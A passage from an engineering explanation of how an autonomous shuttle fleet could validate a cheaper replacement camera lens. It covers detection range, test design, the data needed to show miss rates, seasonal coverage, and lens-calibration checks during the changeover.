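The last row is an improvement because a pedestrian directly in front of the shuttle is no longer at the very edge of both side cameras' views, so the cameras can be checked against each other more effectively. The other rows are losses. If the detector needs an adult to be 37 pixels tall, it now first detects one at 16.0 m, and on a wet road the shuttle would have to slow to 28 km/h to keep its 2 m margin.

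Before fitting any new lenses, the team can shrink the old recordings by about 10% to imitate the lower resolution. If the detector misses people it found in the originals, it may also miss people with the new lens. This test takes a few days and could end the project early. Shrinking the recordings can't imitate the new lens's blur or the extra ten degrees on each side, which the old camera never recorded. A bench test should also compare the brightness of the two lenses. If the new lens lets through half as much light, the signal-to-noise ratio in dark areas falls by about 30%.

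Next, the team mounts a camera with the new lens beside the old one and records the same encounters with both. This quickly shows where the new lens does worse, but it can't show on its own that the new lens meets the miss limit. Even after 3,000 paired encounters in which everyone detected with the old lens is also detected with the new one, the upper bound on additional misses is still one in 1,000, ten times the total miss rate allowed.

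The team still needs its 29,956 clean encounters. All 100 shuttles can collect these in just over three weeks if they carry the extra camera while the old one still controls the driving. The limit for the bodywork sector is ten times stricter, so collecting enough encounters for it would take about 31 weeks at the same rate. Until then, the shuttle could move off only if its ultrasonic sensors also report the space as clear, provided the team has separate evidence for those sensors.

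Three weeks of recordings from June would be a bad basis for approval, however many there were, because they would contain no frost or low winter sun and would show many of the same commuters every morning. The team could stage some of the missing conditions and keep the old lens in service through the winter while the new one records. If the old lenses run out before then, the team should remove the untested conditions from the ODD and say so when it applies to the authority for the extension.

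During the changeover, the fleet will contain both lenses. If a shuttle with a horizontally facing camera has the new lens but still uses the old calibration, it would measure a pedestrian 17.7 m away as 19.6 m away. That 1.9 m error is nearly twice the permitted error. A mechanic could cause this mismatch by replacing a scratched lens without updating the calibration. The software therefore has to check before each trip that the lens and calibration file match, and block the trip if they don't.
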